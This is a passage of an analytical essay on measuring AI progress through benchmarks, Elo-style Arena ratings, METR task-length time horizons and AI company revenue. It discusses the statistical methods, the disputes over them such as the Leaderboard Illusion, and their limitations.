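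A more direct check is to compare the tests with each other. Two tests of mathematical reasoning should rank models in much the same order, and they should agree with each other more than with tests of something else (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as with each other. Sharing a score format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as sharing a subject.

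Some tests seemed to measure the wrong thing. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a question that says Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy scores did correlate more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

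### Putting models in order

The best defence of benchmarks comes from the same data. If tests of knowledge, reasoning and comprehension all rank models similarly, the ranking probably reflects something real, even if nobody can name it precisely. Desai and colleagues also compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large testing project, on 14 shared benchmarks. For ten, the average rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For the other four, where small differences in answer format changed the results, it was 0.25.

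Some rankings also hold up when the harness changes. On the general tasks in *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol beats three other models under all seven harnesses, though each of the other three comes second at least once. The order is less stable on the benchmark's multimodal tasks, where GPT-5.6 Terra beats Sol under three harnesses but trails it by more than ten points under two others. *RefCraft* (2026), a test of web development, found GPT-6 Astra ahead of the Chinese model Kimi K3 under all three harnesses it used, though on only 32 tasks. Whether a ranking holds when the harness changes depends partly on the kind of task.

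Saturation can also be good news. Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a valid test saturates, models have mastered the task. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will be able to do a particular task can write a test for it and record the date a model passes.

Designers can also replace a test with a harder one once models score near the maximum, as they have done in mathematics for years. But each replacement starts a new scale. GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition test and 27% on FrontierMath, and neither score determines the other. To link the two scales, a statistician needs scores from models that took both tests and must assume a curve that relates ability to score.

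## Can Elo ratings serve?

Chess players are tested against each other, so they never needed a series of harder exams. Arpad Elo's rating system, which the US chess federation adopted in 1960, gives each player a number based only on wins, losses and draws. The same method now ranks chatbots. It has no maximum score and no answer key to leak, so it avoids two of the main weaknesses of benchmarks.

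### From wins to ratings

If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Only the difference between the ratings matters.

| Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The Elo formula is the logistic curve in different units, with one unit of log-odds equal to 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. Elo himself assumed that a player's performance is normally distributed from game to game, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012). The two curves give similar predictions except when the rating gap is large. In chess a draw counts as half a win, so the formula predicts a player's share of the points rather than the probability of winning.

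The logistic version of Elo is a rescaling of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength π:

P = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A player's Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀(π) plus an arbitrary constant, where π is the player's strength. Elo ratings therefore have no true zero, and a player rated 3,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,500. Strength does have a true zero, at which a player always loses. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains, doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. This adds about 120 points to the player's Elo rating.

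The model also predicts games between players who have never met. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 9 to 1. Far fewer games are therefore needed to rate the players, but the method assumes that all results reflect one kind of strength.

### Chess engines

Chess is close to an ideal case for this method, because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning chess games. Chess programs also have a long record of ratings. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected ratings from 1957 to 2019 and found an average gain of 37.6 points a year. Over the same period, the computing power the programs used grew by 38% a year.

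Chess programs that used ten times the computing power had ratings about 242 points higher. This is partly because a chess program looks ahead through possible moves and judges the positions they lead to. With ten possible moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead takes 10,000 evaluations, and each extra turn multiplies that number by ten. In experiments with the chess machine Belle, the computer scientist Ken Thompson found that looking one turn further added about 200 points. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, also expected about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed. For the board game Go, Neil Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 246 points from ten times the computing power.

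"The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power" concludes that exponential growth in computing power brings only linear improvement, in contrast to the power laws that economists usually assume. For chess, that conclusion depends on measuring performance in Elo. Ten times the computing power adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about four. A program's Bradley-Terry strength therefore grows roughly as computing power to the power of 0.6, which is a power law. Likewise, a steady gain of 37.6 points a year is linear growth in Elo but exponential growth in strength, which doubles about every 3.2 years.

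In the same analysis, computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in chess ratings. That figure probably understates the contribution of algorithms, because programs and computers improved at the same time. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a study according to which a modern program on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue reached it with far more hardware.

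Even in chess, the Elo scale works less well near the top. The best engines make so few serious errors that they usually draw each other from the normal starting position. If the better engine wins 4% of the games and draws the rest, it scores 52%, which gives it a lead of only 14 points. If perfect play leads to a draw, no engine could do better than draw against a perfect opponent. To get fewer draws, tournament organisers start engines from unbalanced positions, which give one side an advantage the other engine would not have conceded on its own. This spreads the ratings out again, but they then measure skill at a somewhat different game.

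If one side wins every game, no finite rating gap fits the results. The best chess engines no longer lose to people, yet few players would call them infinitely better at chess.

Since 2006, the ratings in the study have come from engines playing each other, not people. The engine Stockfish was rated 3,547 in 2021, 665 points above the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014. The Elo formula turns that gap into odds of 46 to 1, but engines and people rarely play each other.

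### How a vote becomes a rating

The Bradley-Terry model needs only choices between pairs, so researchers also use it outside games. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let language models choose which of two tasks to do. The models' favourite and least favourite kinds of question were typically more than 600 points apart.

Arena, the best-known ranking of chatbots, applies the method to people's choices. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie before seeing the models' names. Arena first used Elo's method, which updates ratings after each game, and later switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together. As of 22 November 2026, its main text ranking covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

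Users may prefer an answer for its length or formatting, so Arena adjusts for style. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the Bradley-Terry model makes it easy to include additional features. In effect, the log-odds of a vote equal the difference between the two models' abilities plus a term for the difference in style. Suppose two models are equally good, but one wins 60% of the votes because it writes longer answers. Without the adjustment, that model would be rated about 70 points higher. With the adjustment, the style term accounts for the advantage and the models get the same rating.

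The right adjustment depends on the setting. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, so it returned to the plain model for search while it studied the difference. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it added corrections for two more biases in a new kind of vote, in which users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to.

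### The Leaderboard Illusion

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena said it would add the publicly released version, which ranked 260th in November 2026.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which has models in the ranking. The researchers found that some companies tested many versions of a model in private and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

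This practice inflates scores even if no version is better than the others. Each measured rating is the model's true rating plus some luck, and the highest of many is likely to include a lot of luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

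They also simulated the gain, but their figures are hard to reconcile. The summary gives about 100 points for ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 for twenty.

Arena rejected much of the study. It replied that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied, and that its own analysis showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank to zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out, correctly, that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a company that picks the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. Even 11 points can matter in a close ranking. In November 2026 the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was only 7 points ahead of the next model.

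Singh and colleagues' other main concern was training data. Developers whose models appear in more battles see more user requests, and users later repeat some of them. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To measure how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

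| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% corresponds to about 200 Elo points, although the model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, did not improve. Arena objected that the contest used 500 fixed requests and was judged by an AI model instead of Arena's voters. The experiment shows that a developer can tune a model to this style of request, but not how many points that would add on the live site.

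The two sides were closer on who received the data than their headline numbers suggest. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, while Arena responded that open models accounted for 40.9%. Arena's figure also includes models with public parameters whose training data or code may not be public. Singh and colleagues counted those separately, at 29.7%, so their total for both groups is 38.6%.

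Arena changed several practices afterwards. Since July 2025 it has given more weight to battles between models that rarely appear, which widened the confidence intervals. In September 2025 it began filtering out voters with abnormal patterns. It also began marking the scores of models tested privately before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also publishes the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold.

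Arena did not adopt the researchers' first recommendation, to publish every private result permanently. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, openly allows every developer to test several versions and still shares the results only with that developer.

### Rivals, voters and requests

Better rules against selective reporting would make the ranking fairer, but they would not give it a fixed unit. A model's rating depends on the other models, the voters and the requests. Arena (2026) listed a separate ranking for software and IT requests on the same day as the main ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon led both, by 7 points in the main ranking and by one point in the software and IT ranking.

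The mix of requests also changes over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that Arena has retired gets no votes on the newer requests, so its rating reflects the older ones. In their simulation, four models competed first mostly on one kind of task and then mostly on another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of the others. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models as effectively retired by early 2025, although Arena officially listed only 47.

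Reweighting the battles cannot fully solve this, because users never voted on retired models' answers to today's requests. A trend over many years would depend on a chain of comparisons, the earliest of which come from different users asking different things. In July 2026, Arena added scores from AI models trained to predict users' preferences (*Product Changelog*, 2026).

Ratings can also bunch together at the top, much as they do among chess engines. Claude Opus 4.6 joined the ranking in February 2026, and in November its stronger setting was only 24 points behind the leader. With that gap, the leader would win about 53% of votes against a nine-month-old model. Chatbots may have improved little in those months, or most of the improvement may no longer show in users' everyday requests. The second explanation is probably at least part of it, given how far maths scores rose in the same year.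 GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the hardest part of FrontierMath in September, but no OpenAI model was in Arena's top 15 in November.

### Preference and ability

Users vote for the answer they prefer, often without being able to check whether it is correct. Someone who asks two chatbots about a drug interaction may not be able to tell which confident reply is wrong. In November 2026, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 ranked 101st on Arena, above GPT-5 (113th) and o3 (119th). The models may be only a few points apart on Arena, but an earlier version of GPT-4o scored far below both o3 and GPT-5 on the competition maths test. Arena (2026) now offers scores adjusted for factuality, and in some other tests professionals compare the answers. Both methods should bring preference closer to correctness.

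Even with perfect judges, the votes would record how often one model beats another, not by how much. Suppose model A explains everything slightly more clearly than model B, and every voter notices. A wins every vote, so the rating gap has no limit, though the difference in ability is small. Suppose also that model C answers everyday questions exactly as B does but can prove new theorems. If nobody in the pool asks for a proof, B and C get the same rating.

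In chess, being better means winning more often, and a narrow win is still a win, but most work isn't a contest. If one model beats another at programming competitions 99.9% of the time, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but the essay on y-axes points out that this doesn't make it 1,000 times better at programming.

You can turn an ordinary test into a contest by treating each question as an opponent. This idea is closely related to item response theory. A model that gets half the questions right has odds of 1 to 1 against the test, and one that gets a third right has odds of 1 to 2, so the first is twice as strong. But these are strengths at answering that set of questions. The same method makes a student who gets six out of ten on a maths test 2.25 times as strong as one who gets four. Odds suit chess because players want to win, but a maths teacher has no similar reason to prefer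 odds to marks.

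## Can the length of tasks AI completes serve?

METR's time horizons are measured in hours of skilled human work, an everyday unit that wins against other chatbots lack. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that AI agents seemed to have the skills for most single steps but to struggle to string many together, so longer tasks should be harder for them.

### How METR calculates a horizon

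METR starts with a set of tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. Since January 2026 the set has contained 228 tasks, mostly in software and research, that take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. A short task might be looking up a fact, and a longer one training a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories.

METR then times people with experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity on the same tasks, typically with about four attempts at each. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half.

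Next, each AI model attempts each task, usually eight times. How long the model takes does not matter. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. The slope β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The curve is the same as in a Rasch model or an Elo rating, with the logarithm of human time in place of task difficulty.

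A model's horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and a slope of 0.6. Its 80% horizon is then 320 × (1/0.8 − 1)^(1/0.6), or about 32 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 54 hours |
| 50% | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 80% | 32 minutes |
| 90% | 8 minutes |
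| 99% | 9 seconds |

If the slope were 1 instead of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 80 minutes. The last row is only a calculation. Nine months after the first paper, one of its main authors wrote in a list of limitations for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could pass more than 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

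A horizon of five hours does not mean that the AI can work alone for five hours, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. It also does not mean that people can safely hand over any task shorter than five hours. Some work is only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

### The record and its versions

METR has changed the test several times and keeps the versions separate on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

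| Version | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.0 | March 2025 | First version, with about 170 tasks |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026 | 228 tasks, including more long ones |
| Correction to 1.1 | March 2026 | Same tasks, with a fault in the curve-fitting removed |
| Update | November 2026 | Much longer and more open-ended tasks |

In the original paper, a METR team including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes. They found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that this growth might have sped up in 2024.

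For the next version, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, leaving out some that developers had withdrawn and others that were never near the frontier. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but the recent trend was steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates from the new data that growth was about 10x a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about 3x a year before 2024. The post forecast a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' compute spending.

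The March correction removed a term that had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so the error had inflated the newest results most, by up to 20%. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12. The horizons of older models changed less, so the correction also slightly lowered the estimate of recent growth.

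METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also states in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and it describes a separate composite index, the MCI. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

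### Why people compare it to Moore's law

The time horizon resembles a transistor count more than any other candidate metric does. It has a familiar unit and a true zero, and its definition sets no upper limit. METR estimated a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released seven years later. The second is about 20,000 times as long, or about 14 doublings. The estimates come from different versions of the test, but an error of a few seconds in the first or a few hours in the second would change the number of doublings only slightly.

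Fithian notes that the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law and that another writer, Steinhardt, compared it to the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Those two charts show physical quantities that people counted or measured directly, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that can change with the statistical model used.

METR does not assume that horizons grow exponentially, however. It fits each model's curve separately, without using the model's release date. If the points fall near a straight line on a logarithmic chart, that is a finding about the models and the tasks, and Fithian does not challenge it in the reanalysis.

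Forecasters mostly want to extend the trend line. According to the limitations list, the paper's most important results were its long-run doubling time of six to seven months and its forecast that models would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in 2030. The horizon of any particular model is much less important, according to the list.

That date depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from 50 minutes to 167 hours takes about 7.6 doublings. Counting from early 2025, a doubling time of seven months means about four and a half years, or the second half of 2029. A doubling time of four months means about two and a half years, or autumn 2027. The whole record supports the slower rate and the years since 2024 support the faster one, so a forecaster has to decide whether the recent speed-up is real and whether it will last.

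### How long does a task take a person?

A transistor is much the same whoever counts it, but the time a task takes varies greatly even among skilled people. In a research note on its statistical methods, METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts take between about one-third and three times the task's true length.

Fithian reports that 29% of the tasks had no valid human timing, so METR used an expert's estimate of their length instead. Timings are especially scarce for the longest tasks. According to METR's announcement of the January version, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions. The researchers' estimates are also noisier than the timings, with 80% of them within a factor of four of the true length.

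Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased group of its own peers. METR partly concedes this, saying that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it timed. METR also ignores failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If two people finish a task in two hours and a third gives up after six, METR records a length of two hours.

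How much these choices matter depends on whether someone wants to know a model's horizon or the speed of progress. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every task and every horizon would look twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's figures for how long tasks take people in several ways and recalculated the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. But in every version, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

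Errors that grow with task length are more serious, and the check could not rule out one of them. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and the estimated horizons of the latest models would be too low. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to test this.

METR's list includes a similar worry from Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher. METR has no human timings for most of the long tasks, so it could be consistently wrong about their length, and therefore about how much progress sped up in 2025. METR replies that task lengths range over a factor of about 10,000, so an error of this kind would barely affect the long-run trend.

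A rough calculation shows that both points are right. If the longest tasks take half as long as METR thinks, the trend over the seven years since GPT-2 loses one of its 14 doublings, and the doubling time goes from 6.0 months to 6.5. But a single year with three doublings loses one of them, and the doubling time goes from four months to six. The evidence for a steady long-run trend is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the trend recently sped up.

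### When the tasks run out

A time horizon has no maximum, but the longest tasks in a test set limit how long a horizon it can measure. No task in the version of the set released in January takes more than 30 hours. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few were left to show where its ability ended.

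METR's research note shows how much the result for this model depends on the analysis. The published 50% horizon was 12 hours. The table lists the results when METR changes one part of the analysis at a time.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | Falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Leave out tasks whose text is public | Falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
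| Use other reasonable success curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

The first row is strange because improving the model's record lowers its score. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. A steep logistic curve implies that such failures are nearly impossible for a strong model, so the fitted curve becomes shallower to account for them and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing these failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

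The second row could mean that Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public tasks. The fall came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved four of them 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 solved them 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate, since Opus 4.6 is also good at this kind of optimisation problem elsewhere. Even so, a few tasks changed the result by 40%.

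The last row comes from a statistical method that METR tried because nobody knows the true length of each task. Researchers added extra noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction is negative because some tasks rank among the longest only because the people who attempted them were unusually slow or someone overestimated how long they would take.

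Nearly all these alternatives would lower the horizons of the latest models, and most of the resulting estimates for Opus 4.6 stay within METR's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of the modelling decisions, and the interval already accounts for that choice. Lee points out that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. With intervals this wide, the doubling could be partly due to chance.

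METR can write longer tasks, as it did for the November update, but each one costs more to write and far more to time, because a skilled person must spend days on it instead of minutes. The original team kept the set small because writing and timing tasks were both so expensive. Timing four people on a one-month task would take 668 working hours.

### When human time is a poor guide to difficulty

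METR's method requires that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with length for tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes. His revised statistical model, which allows for this, predicts success on unseen tasks better than METR's does.

The flat stretch in the relationship between human time and difficulty affects some parts of the record more than others. Between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon rose from 4 minutes to 40, mostly within the flat stretch, so the tenfold increase overstates how much the models improved. The rise from 3 hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 lies above the flat stretch, where difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of time, so the flat stretch can't explain that gain. Fithian concludes that human time is a good signal of difficulty overall, but recommends publishing a chart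 of the relationship next to the horizons, especially when METR adds longer tasks.

Outside software, the link between time and difficulty can be very different. METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. A model with a five-hour horizon in software would then have a horizon of three to eight minutes on such tasks. The limitations list also gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Fithian cites two other studies that question the concept outside software, Kwa and Cheng (2025) and Mertens and colleagues (2026).

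Even in software, longer jobs are not always harder for AI. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect how many hours an engineer would need, yet OpenAI found that price did not predict whether a model would succeed. The METR author who reports this finding says he still does not know why.

A model therefore has a different time horizon for each kind of work, and the gaps can equal years of progress. At one doubling every seven months, a 40-fold gap is about three years of progress, and a 100-fold gap is almost four. If AI automates work at a pace set by the hardest part of each job, dates forecast from the software chart would be years too early. Software still suits METR's purpose, which is partly to find out when AI could speed up AI research.

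### Test tasks and ordinary work

The software tasks also differ from software engineers' daily work. In a 2025 post, METR said that the best models could not reliably do relatively simple computer work such as remote executive assistance, even though they did well on many tests. Witkin draws on differences between METR's tasks and real ones that METR described in its own paper. Since a program must score every answer, the tasks can't be very open-ended. They involve no cooperation or competition with other agents, they rarely limit resources, and they rarely punish mistakes.

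METR adds that the tasks usually need little background knowledge. A new employee may take weeks to learn a company's code, but a test task has to make sense to someone who has never seen it before. METR also tends to write tasks that current models cannot do but that models might manage in a year or two, which could favour work where progress is fast.

Automatic scoring creates a further problem because developers can do reinforcement learning on any task that a program can score, and they train their models on large numbers of such tasks. A model can then improve faster on test tasks than on ordinary work, even if the test never leaks. To avoid overestimating models, METR would have to build tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies use for training. According to the list, this is hard.

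The November update included some tasks with no clear-cut answer. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new kinds of test and told MIT Technology Review that the results did not surprise him. A time horizon measured on tasks that a program can check doesn't capture weakness on tasks like these.

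Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the broadest attack on the chart, using data on how staff at AI companies use their employers' models. Naam calculates that at an 80% success rate, AI can do tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The second figure is higher than the one OpenAI reports because he corrects for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He finds that the horizons forecasters would expect for current models are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

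Forecasters estimated the longer horizons in that comparison from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% horizon. METR did not measure them. The longest 80% horizon Naam cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. The models are not the same, so these ratios are rough too, but they suggest that part of Naam's gap comes from the extrapolation rather than METR's tests.

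METR's definition would also lead people to expect some gap. METR times a generally skilled programmer who is new to the task, while the staff of an AI company know their own systems. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast, so the same work might count as an hour on METR's chart and six minutes at OpenAI. He argues that the remaining gap comes from the messiness of real work.

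He also claims that progress inside OpenAI is much slower than the forecasts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents completed, on their own, research tasks in two ranges of length. The first two rows of the table give these success rates. The last two rows show what METR's formula implies if a curve runs through each pair of rates and each range is represented by its middle value (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

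| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but a little faster than its long-run one. The 80% horizon barely moved. Naam bases his argument on 80% success, so he sees a stall where someone using the 50% horizon would see fast growth. The 80% figures are less reliable because each lies far below two hours, outside the range of the two data points, but Naam's own analysis uses more detailed data and reaches a similar 80% horizon for OpenAI.

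Under METR's formula, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon as long as the slope of the curve stays the same, so the two trends can differ only if the slope changes. METR found in a research note that using one slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than using a separate slope for each. On METR's tasks, then, the choice of success rate makes little difference to the measured speed of progress. In OpenAI's data, the slope seems to have become shallower, with agents improving more on long tasks than on short ones.

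Data from real work have problems that a fixed test avoids. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and they may choose harder ones as the agents improve, which would make success rates rise more slowly than ability. Agents also succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users, so a change in the mix of these jobs would change the average even if the agents stayed the same.

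Employers want to know how much time AI saves, and neither kind of data measures this directly. METR explains in its list that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation. Even if an AI needs human help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. To work out the time saved from a horizon, someone would have to record how long people spend writing requests, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest of the work themselves.

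### Horizons of months and years

The definition becomes unclear for very long tasks. METR's current horizon tasks were all designed for one worker, but METR notes that most projects that take people months involve other people, and it asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that the AI can do a three-year project with as much feedback as an employee gets from a manager, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. When METR wrote this, its tasks involved no back-and-forth with a person, so the data can't settle which reading is right, and each would give a different trend.

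There is also reason to expect the doubling time to shrink. An AI that could do everything a person can do, however long it took, would have an infinite horizon. If such a system is possible, a horizon that doubles at a constant rate would never reach it, so growth would eventually have to become faster than exponential. This argument doesn't apply to Moore's law, because the number of transistors on a chip is always finite.

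Nobody knows when that speed-up would begin or how strong it would be. The AI Futures Project's model for forecasting the arrival of advanced AI has a parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling gets. According to METR's list, there is little data to set this parameter, and changing it alone can move the model's date for the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

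## Can economic value serve?

Time horizons are measured in hours of skilled work, but buyers care about what that work costs and what they can earn from it. Money has some of the properties that a law of AI progress needs, including a true zero. Prices also let economists add up different kinds of work, such as a translated contract and a repaired program, without deciding how many points each deserves.

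*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a modest case for economic indicators, calling them "perhaps the least-bad summary" of AI progress. The price a customer will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to that customer, though not how much more capable the model is. People also understand economic outcomes without explanation. Few could say whether it would matter if the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reached 300, but it is obvious that a doubling of unemployment would matter.

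Economists can look at what AI companies earn, how many people and firms use AI, what it costs to get a task done, or how much paid work AI can do.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Until October 2026, the public knew the revenue of the leading AI companies mostly from announcements and leaks. That month Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus that US companies must publish before they sell shares to the public. The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), and those for the latest quarter come from its *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which covers an update to the filing.

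| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Growth over the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4x |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9x |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 2.4x |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 1.5x |

US rules require an independent audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not of the quarterly ones, so the figures up to 2025 are the most reliable. OpenAI is still a private company and publishes no accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter, almost three times the figure a year earlier. Its source is an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and OpenAI declined to comment.

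Anthropic's revenue is harder to extrapolate than two consecutive years of roughly tenfold growth suggest, because its quarterly growth is less regular. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Revenue would double every 2.3 months at the second-quarter rate and every 5.4 months at the third-quarter rate.

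Profit is a worse guide than revenue. Anthropic made a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from an accounting charge. The company had raised money partly through notes that convert into shares, and the liability it recorded for them grew as its valuation rose. Most of the loss therefore reflected investors' belief that the company was worth more. The operating loss, which excludes this charge, was $0.7 billion.

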